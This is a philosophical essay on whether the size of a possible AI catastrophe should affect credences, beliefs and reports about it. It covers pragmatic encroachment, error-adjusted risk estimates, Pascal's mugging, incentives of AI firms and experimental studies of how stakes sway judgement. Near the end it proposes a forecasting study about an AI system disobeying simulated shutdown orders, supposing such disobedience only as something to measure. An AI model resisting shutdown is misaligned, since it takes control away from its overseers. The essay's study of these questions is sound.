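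The philosopher James Joyce disagrees with Nau about the role of stakes. According to Armendt, Joyce thinks that a credence should be vague only because the evidence is incomplete. If the committee is split and a decision can't wait, the decision-maker can leave out members until the rest agree. This practical step gives her a stand-in to act on, but her actual credence remains as vague as before. The minister could therefore plan for a 10% chance of catastrophe and still say truthfully that her credence is between 1% and 10%. If she records both figures, her colleagues can see what comes from the evidence and what comes from her caution. Joyce's account seems more useful than Nau's for public decisions.

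### Where the evidence allows more than one answer

Permissivists think the same evidence can make more than one attitude reasonable. Quanbeck and Worsnip give the example of two football fans, Liam and Noel, whose statistical model gives Manchester City a 0.9 chance of beating Norwich City. Both have a credence of 0.9 that Manchester City will win, but Liam also believes it outright, while Noel suspends judgement. Quanbeck and Worsnip think neither is making a mistake, because Liam cares more about believing truths, Noel cares more about avoiding errors, and no single balance between the two is correct.

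This leaves room for practical considerations. Suppose your career depends on getting to Foxboro, and you overhear a stranger say that the next train stops there. In Quanbeck and Worsnip's view, the evidence allows you either to believe this or to suspend judgement, and what you stand to lose is a reason to suspend. If you believed it anyway, you would be imprudent, but your belief would be no less justified than if you were only going there on holiday. Pragmatic encroachers would say the stakes make the belief unjustified.

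In the case of AI, this view supports suspending judgement more readily than alarm. Quanbeck and Worsnip are inclined to think that people shouldn't believe a claim if their credence in it is 0.5 or less. If so, someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance shouldn't believe that it will happen, however terrible it would be. Their credence that it won't happen is 0.95, and the evidence may permit them either to believe that it won't or to suspend judgement. In that case, someone who writes safety rules for AI companies has a good practical reason to suspend judgement.

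Quanbeck and Worsnip don't say whether the same freedom extends to credences, but they mention a reason to think it does. It seems absurd that a body of evidence could allow a credence of 0.8136 but rule out both 0.8135 and 0.8137. Evidence about machines that don't exist yet presumably allows a much wider range of credences. Suppose it allows any credence in catastrophe from 1% to 10%. A minister might then choose 10% because a catastrophe would be so bad, and the argument from accuracy would not show that she should have chosen 1%.

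Still, she would seem to gain little. Even if 10% is a reasonable credence, she would count the loss twice when deciding what to do, and the figure would also affect unrelated decisions such as the flood wall. Another minister, more worried about delaying new medicines, could choose 1% for equally practical reasons. It would be simpler for both to report the whole range and then argue about what to do.

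In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), Richard Pettigrew argues that people's attitudes to epistemic risk (the risk of having inaccurate credences) help determine which credences they may hold before they have any evidence. Under the Brier score, for example, a credence of 0.1 risks a score as bad as 0.81, while a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so someone who cares most about avoiding the worst possible score would start at 0.5. Like Gao's rule, this caution raises low credences and lowers high ones. It also doesn't depend on how many people would die, because the Brier score penalizes a false prediction of rain as much as an equally confident false prediction of extinction.

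Thin evidence also doesn't prove that several answers are reasonable. Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, points out that people can mistakenly think their evidence leaves them a choice. Yampolskiy's 99.99% and LeCun's complete lack of worry might both be reasonable responses to the same facts, but it seems more likely that at least one of them has misjudged the evidence. Their disagreement doesn't show which.

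### Could it be right to believe in doom because it helps?

Holding a belief about AI also has effects. Suppose Nadia, a safety researcher, and her colleague Tom both give catastrophe a 5% chance. If they gave it 30%, Nadia would work twice as hard, but Tom would despair and resign. These are stakes of holding a belief, like those in Pascal's wager. Pragmatists about reasons think such effects can be real reasons for or against believing something.

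The usual objection, which Leary (2021) explains in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, is that these are reasons of the wrong kind. If your boss is extremely intelligent, that is the right kind of reason to admire her, because it makes her admirable, whereas the prospect of being promoted for admiring her is the wrong kind. Similarly, the danger a bear poses is the right kind of reason to fear it, but the fact that it will attack you if you are afraid is the wrong kind of reason not to. Nadia's extra work, like the promotion, would make the belief useful to have, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

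Evidentialists such as Derek Parfit and Nishi Shah, discussed in Lee's *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (2024), deny that there are practical reasons for belief. They still need to explain why Nadia seems to have one. A common strategy, described in *The Game of Belief* (2019), is to say that she really has a reason for something else, such as wanting the belief, trying to acquire it, or behaving as if she had it.

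Fogal replies that people often have practical reasons to be in some state, such as being free of debt or having lower blood pressure. People don't usually treat these as reasons only to want to be in that state, so Nadia can have a real reason to be more worried about AI. But Fogal doesn't think this usually affects what it is rational for her to believe here and now. She can't become more worried just by deciding to, because people's confidence forms largely automatically in response to what they take to be evidence. Her reason also supports a credence of 30% whatever the evidence is, whereas how far evidence should move her depends on how strong it is and on what she already thinks.

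Nadia could still try to raise her credence indirectly, for example by reading only frightening scenarios. This might work, but only by giving her a biased selection of the evidence, and her exaggerated fear would then also affect decisions that have nothing to do with her motivation.

Practical reasons are also hard to combine with evidence. If you have equally good practical reasons for two options, you may choose either, but if the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, you should suspend judgement. Berker (2018) considers how the two kinds of reason would combine and concludes, in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, that there are no practical reasons for belief. Quanbeck and Worsnip answer that in many cases the two kinds don't have to be added together, because the evidence determines which attitudes are permissible and practical reasons then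 determine which of those to adopt. If this answer extends to credences, Nadia's motivation could justify a credence of 30% only if 30% was already reasonable on the evidence. Tom could then have an equally good reason to stay at 5%.

Leary argues that people who accept practical reasons for belief should reject pragmatic encroachment. In her version of the bank case, Hannah will lose her home if she can't deposit her pay cheque by Sunday. This gives Hannah a practical reason not to believe that the bank will be open on Saturday, but in Leary's view the belief would be as well justified as when nothing depended on it. Similarly, the size of a possible catastrophe may be a reason for the engineer not to believe that her system is safe, without weakening her evidence.

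Sometimes holding a belief affects whether it is true. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance if the government does nothing and a 2% chance if it funds a large safety programme, and the minister will fund the programme only if she thinks the chance is above 5%. If she believes the chance is 20%, she decides to fund it, which lowers the chance to 2%. Once she believes it is 2%, she decides not to fund it, and the chance returns to 20%. Armendt discusses an old story with the same structure, in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, only to find that Death had always planned to meet him there. If Death can reliably predict where the man will go, the man has reason to prefer the other city as soon as he settles on one. The minister can escape her problem more easily by asking for two forecasts, one with the programme and one without, because neither changes as she wavers.

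Nadia and Tom don't need to change their credences either. Fogal, following the philosopher Laura Soter, thinks people can deliberately stop a belief from having its usual effects on what they think and do, which Soter calls "gating". They do this whenever they lie or reason from an assumption they don't accept. Nadia can work as hard as she would if the chance were 30%, and Tom can try not to dwell on the 5% when he gets home. In the Foxboro train case, Fogal thinks you may believe the stranger, but with your career at stake, you are at fault if you get on without checking. Likewise, the engineer might believe her system is safe and still refuse to treat that belief as a reason to release it until the remaining tests are finished.

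## Can the size of a possible catastrophe be evidence about how likely it is?

In Armendt's example, the news that John's cautious sister had gone sailing was evidence of fair weather. The size of an AI catastrophe could likewise be evidence about how likely it is, if size is correlated with something that makes the catastrophe more or less likely.

### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Suppose a company argues that the chance of its new system causing a catastrophe is one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a figure like this is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, let A be the claim that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

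*P*(X) = *P*(X | A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X | not-A) × *P*(not-A).

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term is just under one in a billion, and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total probability of catastrophe is therefore about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the company's figure. Ord and colleagues use a risk of one in 1,000 given a flaw in their own example, and get a total of just over one in a million.

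The formula doesn't include the number of people who would die. If the company had argued that the chance of the system deleting somebody's holiday photos was one in a billion, and the other numbers were the same, the answer would still be one in 100,000. The stakes affect only whether the correction is worth making. An extra one in a million chance deserves attention when the outcome is a billion deaths, as Ord and colleagues say, but not when it is a house fire.

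Estimating the chance of a serious flaw at one in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all biomedical journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones, they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of their papers. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, although they know that a mistake could kill. Neither figure is about safety arguments, but those go wrong too. The argument that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory was safe relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions without destroying the Moon or the stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe a place where such a collision had destroyed everything. They corrected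 for this and still estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

As that case shows, a mistake in an argument for safety doesn't make the thing dangerous. The hardest term to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and the final estimate depends nearly entirely on it. If that probability were one in a million instead of 1%, the company's risk estimate of one in a billion would rise only to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that for the Large Hadron Collider, the much bigger machine near Geneva, hardly anyone has much idea what this probability is.

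A second argument helps if it could still be right when the first is wrong. Physicists argued that any black holes the Geneva collider made would evaporate at once. They added that if black holes didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge either, so we would already know from the ones made by cosmic rays whether they were dangerous. And if both arguments failed, any black hole able to swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An AI company could similarly collect evidence that a system won't try to cause harm, and separate evidence that it couldn't do much harm if it tried. But if the same faulty test produced both kinds of evidence, the second would add little.

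Without such support, extremely small probability estimates mean very little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference put the chance of a disaster at the Geneva collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger than that, so the exact exponent hardly matters.

The same formula lowers estimates that are extremely high. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, for example, falls to about 96% if there is a 5% chance that the argument for it is flawed and a 20% chance of catastrophe in that case. The chance of survival rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 25. For estimates in between, a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw makes almost no difference, but arguments about future AI are usually much more likely to be flawed than that. Suppose a forecaster's argument gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, and she thinks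 there is a 50% chance that it is wrong. If her estimate without the argument would be 1%, she should settle on 3%. If it would be 20%, she should settle on 12.5%. The size of the catastrophe doesn't determine whether the correction raises or lowers her estimate.

The possibility of error matters only when there is some reason to think that the mistake would make one choice more dangerous than another. So this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though any argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. They argue that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so the world seems just as likely to end if you hold on to it.

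### Does a 1% chance need an argument?

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, applies the same idea to whole models of the future. As an invented example, suppose a minister has 99% credence in a model on which preventing extinction would save 10 billion lives, and 1% in a model on which it would save 10 trillion because humanity would have a very long future. The expected number of lives saved is about 110 billion, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the model she thinks is almost certainly wrong. If she used only the model she finds most likely, her estimate would be 10 billion.

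Chappell's targets include the philosopher David Thorstad, who had argued that the case for making extinction prevention an overwhelming priority depends on the "time of perils" hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon become very low and stay that way. If the risk stayed high instead, surviving one danger would only give humanity a short time until the next. Thorstad concluded that the hypothesis is probably false. Chappell replies that showing it is probably false isn't enough, because even a 1% chance of an enormous future makes the expected stakes enormous, unless some equally large danger on the other side cancels it out.

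Considering the 10 trillion lives does not change the minister's 1% credence in the second model. She uses the number of lives only when she multiplies it by that credence, so her reasoning is not credal pragmatism.

Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 post on the blog Reflective Altruism, by asking where the 1% comes from. Hypotheses with enormous stakes are easy to invent, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Thorstad would readily give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most such hypotheses must get very low probabilities, because they are mutually exclusive and at most 100 mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a probability of 1% each.

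The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that produce the largest numbers also combine three claims: the risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, it will fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for a million years or more. If someone gave the first claim a probability of 10%, and each of the others 10% given the ones before it, the whole hypothesis would have a probability of one in 1,000. Thorstad wants evidence for such claims before anyone gives them a probability large enough to matter.

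Chappell answered that the post was about a mistake people make after choosing their probabilities, when they treat a model as irrelevant because it is probably false. The post was never meant to show that 1% is the right number. Chappell also denied that the burden of proof falls only on people who take the time of perils seriously, since reasonable people disagree about which claims are initially implausible. In a footnote to the post, Chappell had already accepted that people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it deserves one.

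These positions are compatible. Chappell is right about what follows from a credence of 1%, but the size of the future is no reason to have that credence, as Thorstad correctly argues. People go wrong when they see an enormous number, ask themselves whether they can be sure that the chance is below 1%, and settle on 1% because they can't. They wouldn't ask this about a similar claim if nothing important depended on it, so the stakes have affected their credence without their noticing. The minister could check for this by asking whether she would give 1% to an equally specific but unimportant claim, such as that people will still play chess in a million years, on evidence of the same quality.

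Judging a credence by whether it sounds overconfident is also risky. A commenter on Chappell's post argued that anyone who gives the time of perils hypothesis a 10% chance must also think extinction almost impossible in each later century, which sounds overconfident too. The commenter soon withdrew the objection. Suppose a species that survives to its hundredth century has a one in 100 chance of going extinct in that century, one that survives to its thousandth has a one in 1,000 chance, and so on. None of these numbers seems unreasonably low, because a species that has survived for 1,000 centuries has shown that it is hard to wipe out. Yet if the risk falls this way, the expected length of the future is infinite.

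### Claims of enormous influence

Sometimes the size of the stakes makes a claim less likely. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. Even if you think he is almost certainly lying, he can name a far bigger number in a few more words. If your probability for his story falls more slowly than the number grows, the expected loss from refusing soon seems far greater than five dollars.

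*Pascal's mugging*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a reply by the economist Robin Hanson. If one person can decide the fate of a million others who have no such power in return, only about one person in a million can be in that position. So before you look at any other evidence, you should put your chance of being in it at about one in a million. If the stranger says a billion instead, the chance falls to about one in a billion. The expected number of deaths is about one either way, so he gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

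This is not pragmatic encroachment, because the number of people is part of the stranger's claim. Someone with nothing at stake who overheard the conversation would have the same reason to doubt that you had such power.

Yudkowsky thinks that some penalty of this kind is needed, but in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) he warns against making it impossible to overcome. In one example, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data from telescopes. A colleague rejects them because, if they were true, humanity could have so many descendants that people alive today would have implausibly large influence. No further data could change the colleague's mind. Ordinary evidence can overcome less extreme odds. For example, if you toss a coin 20 times and write down the results, you will end up believing in a sequence that had about one chance in a million of coming up.

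Yudkowsky applies this to the future of humanity. If the part of the universe that people could reach might support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and all of it depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far, the penalty gives them a prior probability of roughly 10⁻⁶⁸ of being in such a special position. Yudkowsky thinks that simply looking around the room is enough to overcome this, because hardly anyone except an early human would have such experiences. (If future civilisations ran huge numbers of simulations of early humans, that would be weaker evidence.)

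The penalty is on having influence over a catastrophe, not on dying in one. If AI killed everyone alive, being a victim would not be unusual. So Hanson's argument is a reason to doubt that a randomly chosen person can decide whether AI kills everyone, but not to doubt that it will. The engineer who has to sign the release form for a powerful system also has good evidence that she isn't a randomly chosen person. The penalty might even make extinction seem more likely, because people today would not have extraordinary influence over the future if hardly anyone lived after them.

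*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. Even the median expert's estimate, which assumes slow progress, is 1%. Yudkowsky likewise complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal to high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. However, the reliability of a stated probability depends on the person giving it, who may have something to gain.

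### Warnings and reassurances

Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* had a simpler reason to distrust the stranger. Someone who can get five dollars by naming a huge number will name one whether or not the threat is real. One commenter added that if you habitually took such threats seriously, other people would use them to manipulate you.

Suppose the minister gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance, and a researcher then warns her about it. Suppose also that he was 80% likely to give this warning if the danger is real and 20% likely if it is not. The warning then multiplies her odds by four, and her credence should rise to about 7.5%. But if he wants attention and was 80% likely to warn her either way, she should stay at 2%. His motive to exaggerate is a reason to ignore the warning but not to go below 2%, because the motive doesn't make the danger any less likely.

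*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* suggests that well-known bloggers who write about existential risk have a motive of this kind, because they succeed by telling stories that other people can respond to, much as improv actors keep a scene going by never saying no. That may help explain why frightening stories spread. But a post that calls the danger nonsense can also attract plenty of replies, so the popularity of either kind of post is poor evidence about AI.

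People also have reasons to play danger down. Ord and colleagues warn that someone who builds a model with a desired answer in mind is likely to find it, whether they support a project and want to show it is safe or oppose it and want to show it is dangerous. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of calling its system safe if it is safe, and a 90% chance if it is dangerous. If the minister starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that the system is dangerous, the company's statement that it is safe should lower this only to about 1.9%.

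A larger possible catastrophe makes both problems worse. It brings more attention to people who warn about it, and gives a company more reason to fear what regulators would do if they believed the warnings. A statement is more informative when the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to warn the public, which is hard to explain as a sales pitch. A company's own warnings about AI are less clearly against its interests, if Marcus is right that talk of extinction attracts investors. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess a risk as objectively as possible and another try to show that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work. The minister would then learn more from the arguments that survived this criticism than from guessing at anybody's motives.

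### Do people try harder to prevent bigger disasters?

Reading lights on aircraft fail far more often than wings do, largely because engineers work harder to prevent wing failures, which would be disastrous. Someone who knew nothing about aircraft except how bad each failure would be could sensibly guess that wing failures are rarer. If people likewise work harder to prevent worse AI catastrophes, the size of a possible catastrophe is some evidence that it won't happen.

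But people can know that the stakes are high and still get things wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that a model can fail even in a hard science, in a serious experiment with known high stakes. More effort might have found the missing reaction, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

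The effort also has to come from the people who can prevent the disaster. Governments spend large sums on assessing the risk of asteroid impacts, although experts put the chance of a large one at about one in a billion per year, and nobody profits from making an impact more likely. With AI, the abilities that would make a system dangerous may also make it valuable. A bigger possible catastrophe might therefore come with bigger profits and more haste, which would make the catastrophe more likely.

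Suppose delaying an AI system's release by a month would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the catastrophe would cause 10,000 units of losses worldwide. The delay is then worth 10 units to the world. If the company's owners would bear only 100 of the 10,000 units, the delay is worth 0.1 units to them, less than the 2 units the company would lose in sales. They will release the system now unless they care about other people's losses or a government makes them pay for the risk. If the catastrophe were twice as bad but outsiders bore all the extra harm, the owners would have no additional reason to wait.

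Human extinction would kill the owners of AI companies too, so they have a stronger motive to be careful than someone whose factory pollutes a distant river. But they may not believe in the danger. Suppose five companies could each release a similar system, and each will do so if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%. Four estimate 1% and hold back, while the fifth estimates 0.05% and goes ahead. The other four may then decide that waiting achieves nothing, which is close to the reasoning Coxon described at Anthropic.

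So a larger possible catastrophe may lead to more prevention, more competition, or both. To find out which effect is stronger, the minister would have to look at how much companies spend on safety, how often they delay a release, and what has gone wrong before. Once she has taken this evidence into account, she should not lower her credence again on the grounds that people try hard to prevent terrible things.

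## Do high stakes in fact change people's judgements?

Many philosophers think Hannah no longer knows that the bank will be open once an enormous fine depends on it, and they expect other people to agree. Since about 2010, researchers have tested whether people do by giving them stories like hers. Psychologists have also measured how confident people feel, and how probable they think something is, when a mistake would have serious consequences. These experiments can show that people respond to stakes, but not that it is rational to do so.

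### Does Bob know that the bank will be open?

The first results were discouraging for defenders of encroachment. Two studies from 2010, one by Buckwalter and one by Feltz and Zarpentine, reported that raising the stakes made no clear difference to whether people said a character knew something. *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism* (Francis, Beaman and Hansen, 2019) lists a third study from that year as finding an effect, but *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2017) lists the same study among those that did not.

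Rose and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries. Each person read one of two versions of a story much like Hannah's, in which Bob says he knows the bank will be open on Saturday because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. The deposit isn't urgent in one version, but in the other a very important cheque that Bob and his wife have written will bounce unless the money is in their account before Monday morning.

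Rose and colleagues excluded people who had misunderstood how important the deposit was, which left 3,530. Of these, 85% said that Bob's claim to know was true when little was at stake, and 82% said so when a lot was. Some might have been answering from Bob's point of view, so a second question offered a choice between "Bob knows" and "Bob thinks he knows, but doesn't". The share who said that Bob knew fell to 63% when the stakes were low and 58% when they were high. Changing the question therefore lowered the figures by more than 20 percentage points, while raising the stakes lowered them by at most 5.

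A refused cheque may not be bad enough to change people's judgements. Francis and colleagues used a story about Elaine, a medical researcher who correctly follows a checklist while making a vaccine. In the mildest version, a mistake would give one volunteer something like a cold. In the others, it would kill one, 15 or 100 volunteers after days of excruciating pain. The 97 participants read all four versions, along with four versions each of five other stories. Some rated how far they agreed that Elaine knows she is making the vaccine correctly, and others rated how far they agreed that she doesn't know. The number of deaths had no detectable effect on either rating.

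### How many times should Peter check?

In 2012 the philosopher Ángel Pinillos instead asked participants how many times Peter, a student, has to proofread his two-page paper before he knows that it contains no typos. In one story the paper is only a rough draft, while in the other Peter could lose his scholarship over a single typo. Participants gave higher numbers when the scholarship was at stake, and later experiments have repeatedly found the same.

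Francis and colleagues then asked 109 people this kind of question about the vaccine and their other stories. This time the stakes mattered, and people wanted Elaine to consult her checklist more often when a mistake would kill volunteers. But their answers levelled off at about 15 deaths, and raising the number to 100 made little difference. If people respond to AI in the same way, they may demand no more evidence about a system that could kill everyone than about one that could kill a roomful of people.

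*A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* reports the same contrast in 17 populations across 11 countries. Stakes had no detectable effect on whether people judged that a character with fixed evidence had knowledge, but they did affect how much evidence people said the character needed.

One explanation is that "has to" invites people to say what Peter ought to do. A student who might lose his scholarship should probably read his paper several times, even if he knows after the second reading that it has no typos. Francis and colleagues defend the method by noting that some people in the vaccine experiment said Elaine would never know, however often she checked, which would be an odd answer to a question about how often she should check. But only 2% of answers were "never" when people were asked how often a character needs to check before knowing, compared with 22% when they were asked how often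 the character could check and still not know. The stakes had no clear overall effect on how many people answered "never".

Asking whether Bob knows has a different weakness. Participants who read that Bob is sure about the bank despite the high stakes may assume he has better evidence than the story mentions, which could hide an effect of stakes. Pinillos's question largely avoids this problem because participants decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. Another possibility is that people think knowledge requires more evidence than they insist on when they say that somebody knows something.

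### Taking back a claim to know

Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, used a third method. Participants imagined telling a colleague, Peter, that they knew the bank would be open the next day, a Saturday, because they had been there on a Saturday three weeks earlier. Their partner then phoned. Depending on the version, the call was about watering the plants, a bill that would make it a disaster if their pay cheque wasn't deposited by Saturday, or a sign saying that another branch no longer opened on Saturdays. Peter then asked whether they stood by what they had said.

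Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated the experiment and added two variations, with 100 people for each kind of call. In one, you have said that Peter knows the bank will be open, and it is your partner who asks whether you stand by this. In the other, people first chose whether to say that they knew, and only those who did so went on to the phone call. These are the percentages who took back the claim:

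| Experiment | Plants | Urgent bill | Sign at another branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinges and Zakkou | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Shurakov, repeat | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| Shurakov, claim about Peter | 11% | 61% | 94% |
| Shurakov, claim people chose to make | 6% | 43% | 95% |

The urgent bill had a far larger effect than the difference in stakes in Bob's story, but a smaller effect than new evidence about the bank. One reason may be that readers imagine speaking for themselves. Alexander Jackson, in *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?*, suggests that stories about other people may be too "psychologically distant" to produce the effects that stakes have in real life.

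The third row is hard to explain if only the knower's own stakes matter. The bill is yours, not Peter's, but most people still took back the claim that he knows. This fits Grimm's suggestion that the highest stakes count, whoever they belong to. It also fits contextualism, because the conversation has become one in which a mistake would be serious.

Shurakov thinks the results seriously challenge purism too. A purist can reply that standing by a claim means vouching for it to someone who may act on it. If you had a bill to pay, you might sensibly refuse to vouch for the bank's hours even though you knew them. Shurakov thinks Dinges and Zakkou have already answered this kind of explanation, but neither experiment asked people whether their original claim had been false. If people who took back the claim also said it had been false, the purist's reply would be less convincing.

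### How pressure affects confidence

Gao's credal pragmatism relies on experiments by the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues on the need for closure, which is the desire for a definite answer rather than uncertainty. Gao describes a 1987 experiment in which Mayseless and Kruglanski asked people to identify 12 digits that flashed very briefly. Participants could look at each digit as often as they liked, and they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every look.

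To make one group want a quick answer, the experimenters said that forming clear-cut opinions is closely connected with high intelligence. They made another group afraid of mistakes by offering an attractive reward only for getting all 12 digits right. A third group had no special instructions. The average results were:

| | Wanted a quick answer | No special instructions | Feared a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
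| Confidence after first look | 51 | 35 | 27 |
| Number of looks | 3.2 | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Confidence on stopping | 78 | 58 | 91 |

After the same brief look, people who feared a mistake were about half as confident as people who wanted a quick answer. This is good evidence that practical pressures can change how confident people say they are. But those who feared a mistake kept looking, and they were at least as confident as the others when they stopped. So high stakes can lower people's confidence at first but leave them more confident in the end, if they can easily get more evidence.

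Gao thinks the last row counts against the view that pressure changes only the credence needed for belief. If haste lowered that threshold, the people in a hurry should have stopped at a lower confidence than the people with no special instructions, but they stopped at a higher one. This inference assumes that people stop looking when they start to believe. Someone who gives up at 58 may just be bored, without believing that the digit was a 7.

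The experiment also doesn't establish Gao's proposal that caution pulls credences towards 0.5. The people who feared a mistake began with a confidence of 27, further from 50 than the 35 of those given no special instructions. This doesn't necessarily refute Gao, because 0 on this scale meant no confidence in the answer, not certainty that it was wrong. The result fits more easily with the version in which cautious people give each piece of evidence less weight.

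Later experiments found that noise, time pressure and dull tasks can also make people more confident of their answers. But in three experiments by Webster in 1993, people who feared mistakes ended up the least confident. In the first, their confidence averaged 5.7, compared with 8.4 for people under no special pressure and 10.5 for people who wanted closure. Gao attributes the high final confidence in the digit experiment to the extra looks, and the low final confidence in Webster's experiments to extra caution. Both explanations are plausible, but a theory that allows either result doesn't predict how confident an AI safety team will be after months of anxious testing.

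### When a worse outcome seems more likely

In other experiments, people estimate a probability directly. In *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), people saw a map of a possible training area for Royal Air Force pilots, with white squares for land and blue ones for a river. They estimated the chance that any falling debris would land on the white squares. Some read that the white area was a densely populated town, where debris would kill anybody beneath it, while others read that it was uninhabitable wasteland. People gave higher estimates for the town, even though the map was the same.

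The difference disappeared when the story added that this was the only airspace available, so the air force would have to use it anyway. This suggests that people's estimates go up when someone might act on them and an underestimate would do more harm than an overestimate, not just because the outcome is bad.

Professional forecasters sometimes do something similar. In two experiments, 363 weather forecasters in Southeast Asia issued warnings by choosing a square on a grid, with the severity of the damage along one side and its likelihood along the other. Although they already had a numerical probability, such as 60–80%, and could show the severity separately, they tended to choose a higher likelihood for worse damage. The effect varied between countries. It appeared in the Philippines but not Indonesia in the first experiment, and in Indonesia but not the Philippines in the second. When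 forecasters in the second experiment translated warnings back into percentages, they again tended to give higher numbers for worse damage. Some may have been comparing the risk with what is usual, since a 40% chance of a disastrous flood is high for such a rare event.

A common explanation for such results is asymmetric loss, which means that an error in one direction costs more than an equally large error in the other. Suppose an adviser's evidence supports a 1% chance of catastrophe. She will pay a penalty equal to the squared error of the figure she reports, multiplied by ten if the catastrophe happens. If she reports *q*, her expected penalty is

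10 × 0.01 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.99 × *q*².

This is lowest when *q* = 0.1 / 1.09, or about 9%. The adviser can report 9% while her credence stays at 1%, whereas the earlier forecaster raised her credence itself under a similar penalty.

A minister who knows about the tenfold penalty can recover the adviser's credence by dividing the odds by ten. But if she takes the 9% at face value and multiplies the odds by ten again for safety, she will arrive at about 50%. The weather forecasters' translations suggest this could happen, because many of them seemed to add to a severe warning rather than correct for possible exaggeration.

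Asymmetric loss might also explain judgements about knowledge. To decide whether Hannah knows that the bank will be open, people estimate how strong her evidence is. When she faces a fine, overestimating the evidence is a worse mistake than underestimating it, so they choose a lower estimate and conclude that she doesn't know. A purist can then say that their judgement about Hannah is wrong, even though their caution is sensible.

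A version of Peter's story supports this. Participants were asked how many times he would have to proofread his paper before they themselves would be 70% or 90% certain that no typos remained. Across both levels of certainty, the 109 people in the final analysis wanted an average of 4.1 readings when the scholarship was at risk and 2.2 when it wasn't. The wording fixed the level of certainty, so a rising threshold for knowledge can't easily explain the difference. But credal pragmatism would predict the same result, and the experiment can't show whether people's credences changed or only the answers they were prepared to give.

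### Has anyone tested AI forecasters?

No published study up to 2026 seems to have isolated this effect in forecasts about AI, or to have measured whether forecasters demand more evidence when the possible harm is greater. Existing surveys can't settle the matter, because people who expect the worst catastrophes may also give the highest probabilities, but both could result from expecting AI to become very powerful. Asking about disasters of different sizes wouldn't be enough alone, because a consistent forecaster can't give extinction a higher probability than a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the people alive, even if the severity of extinction has inflated their estimate of it.

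A better experiment would keep the event the same and change only what depends on it. Suppose a developer plans to give an AI system 1,000 simulated orders to shut down, and forecasters with the same records of earlier tests estimate the chance that it will disobey at least once. For half of the forecasters, chosen at random, a hospital will lose a £100,000 donation if the system disobeys. For the rest, nothing depends on the result. Because the stakes are assigned at random, they give no evidence about how the system will behave.

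The organisers could use some forecasters' estimates to decide whether to insure the donation, and tell the other forecasters that insurance is unavailable. If asymmetric loss is the explanation, estimates should rise mainly when they affect the insurance decision. Each forecaster could also give a private estimate, paid for accuracy under an ordinary Brier score, and say how many more successful tests they would need before relying on the system to obey. If the stakes changed only the number of tests, that would suggest that stakes affect how much evidence people want but not how probable they think disobedience is.

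A study would benefit from including a system whose records support an 80% chance of disobedience. With a tenfold penalty for missing disobedience, the best figure to report would be about 98%, but a pull towards 50% as strong as the one in Gao's peanut example would lower the estimate to 70%. At 1%, both effects would raise the estimate, so a study that used only unlikely events couldn't easily tell them apart.

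## What may scientists and forecasters report or assert about AI catastrophe?

An adviser who reports 9% when her credence is 1% is letting the consequences of a mistake affect what she says. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether scientists may let such consequences affect their conclusions. They call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

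### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

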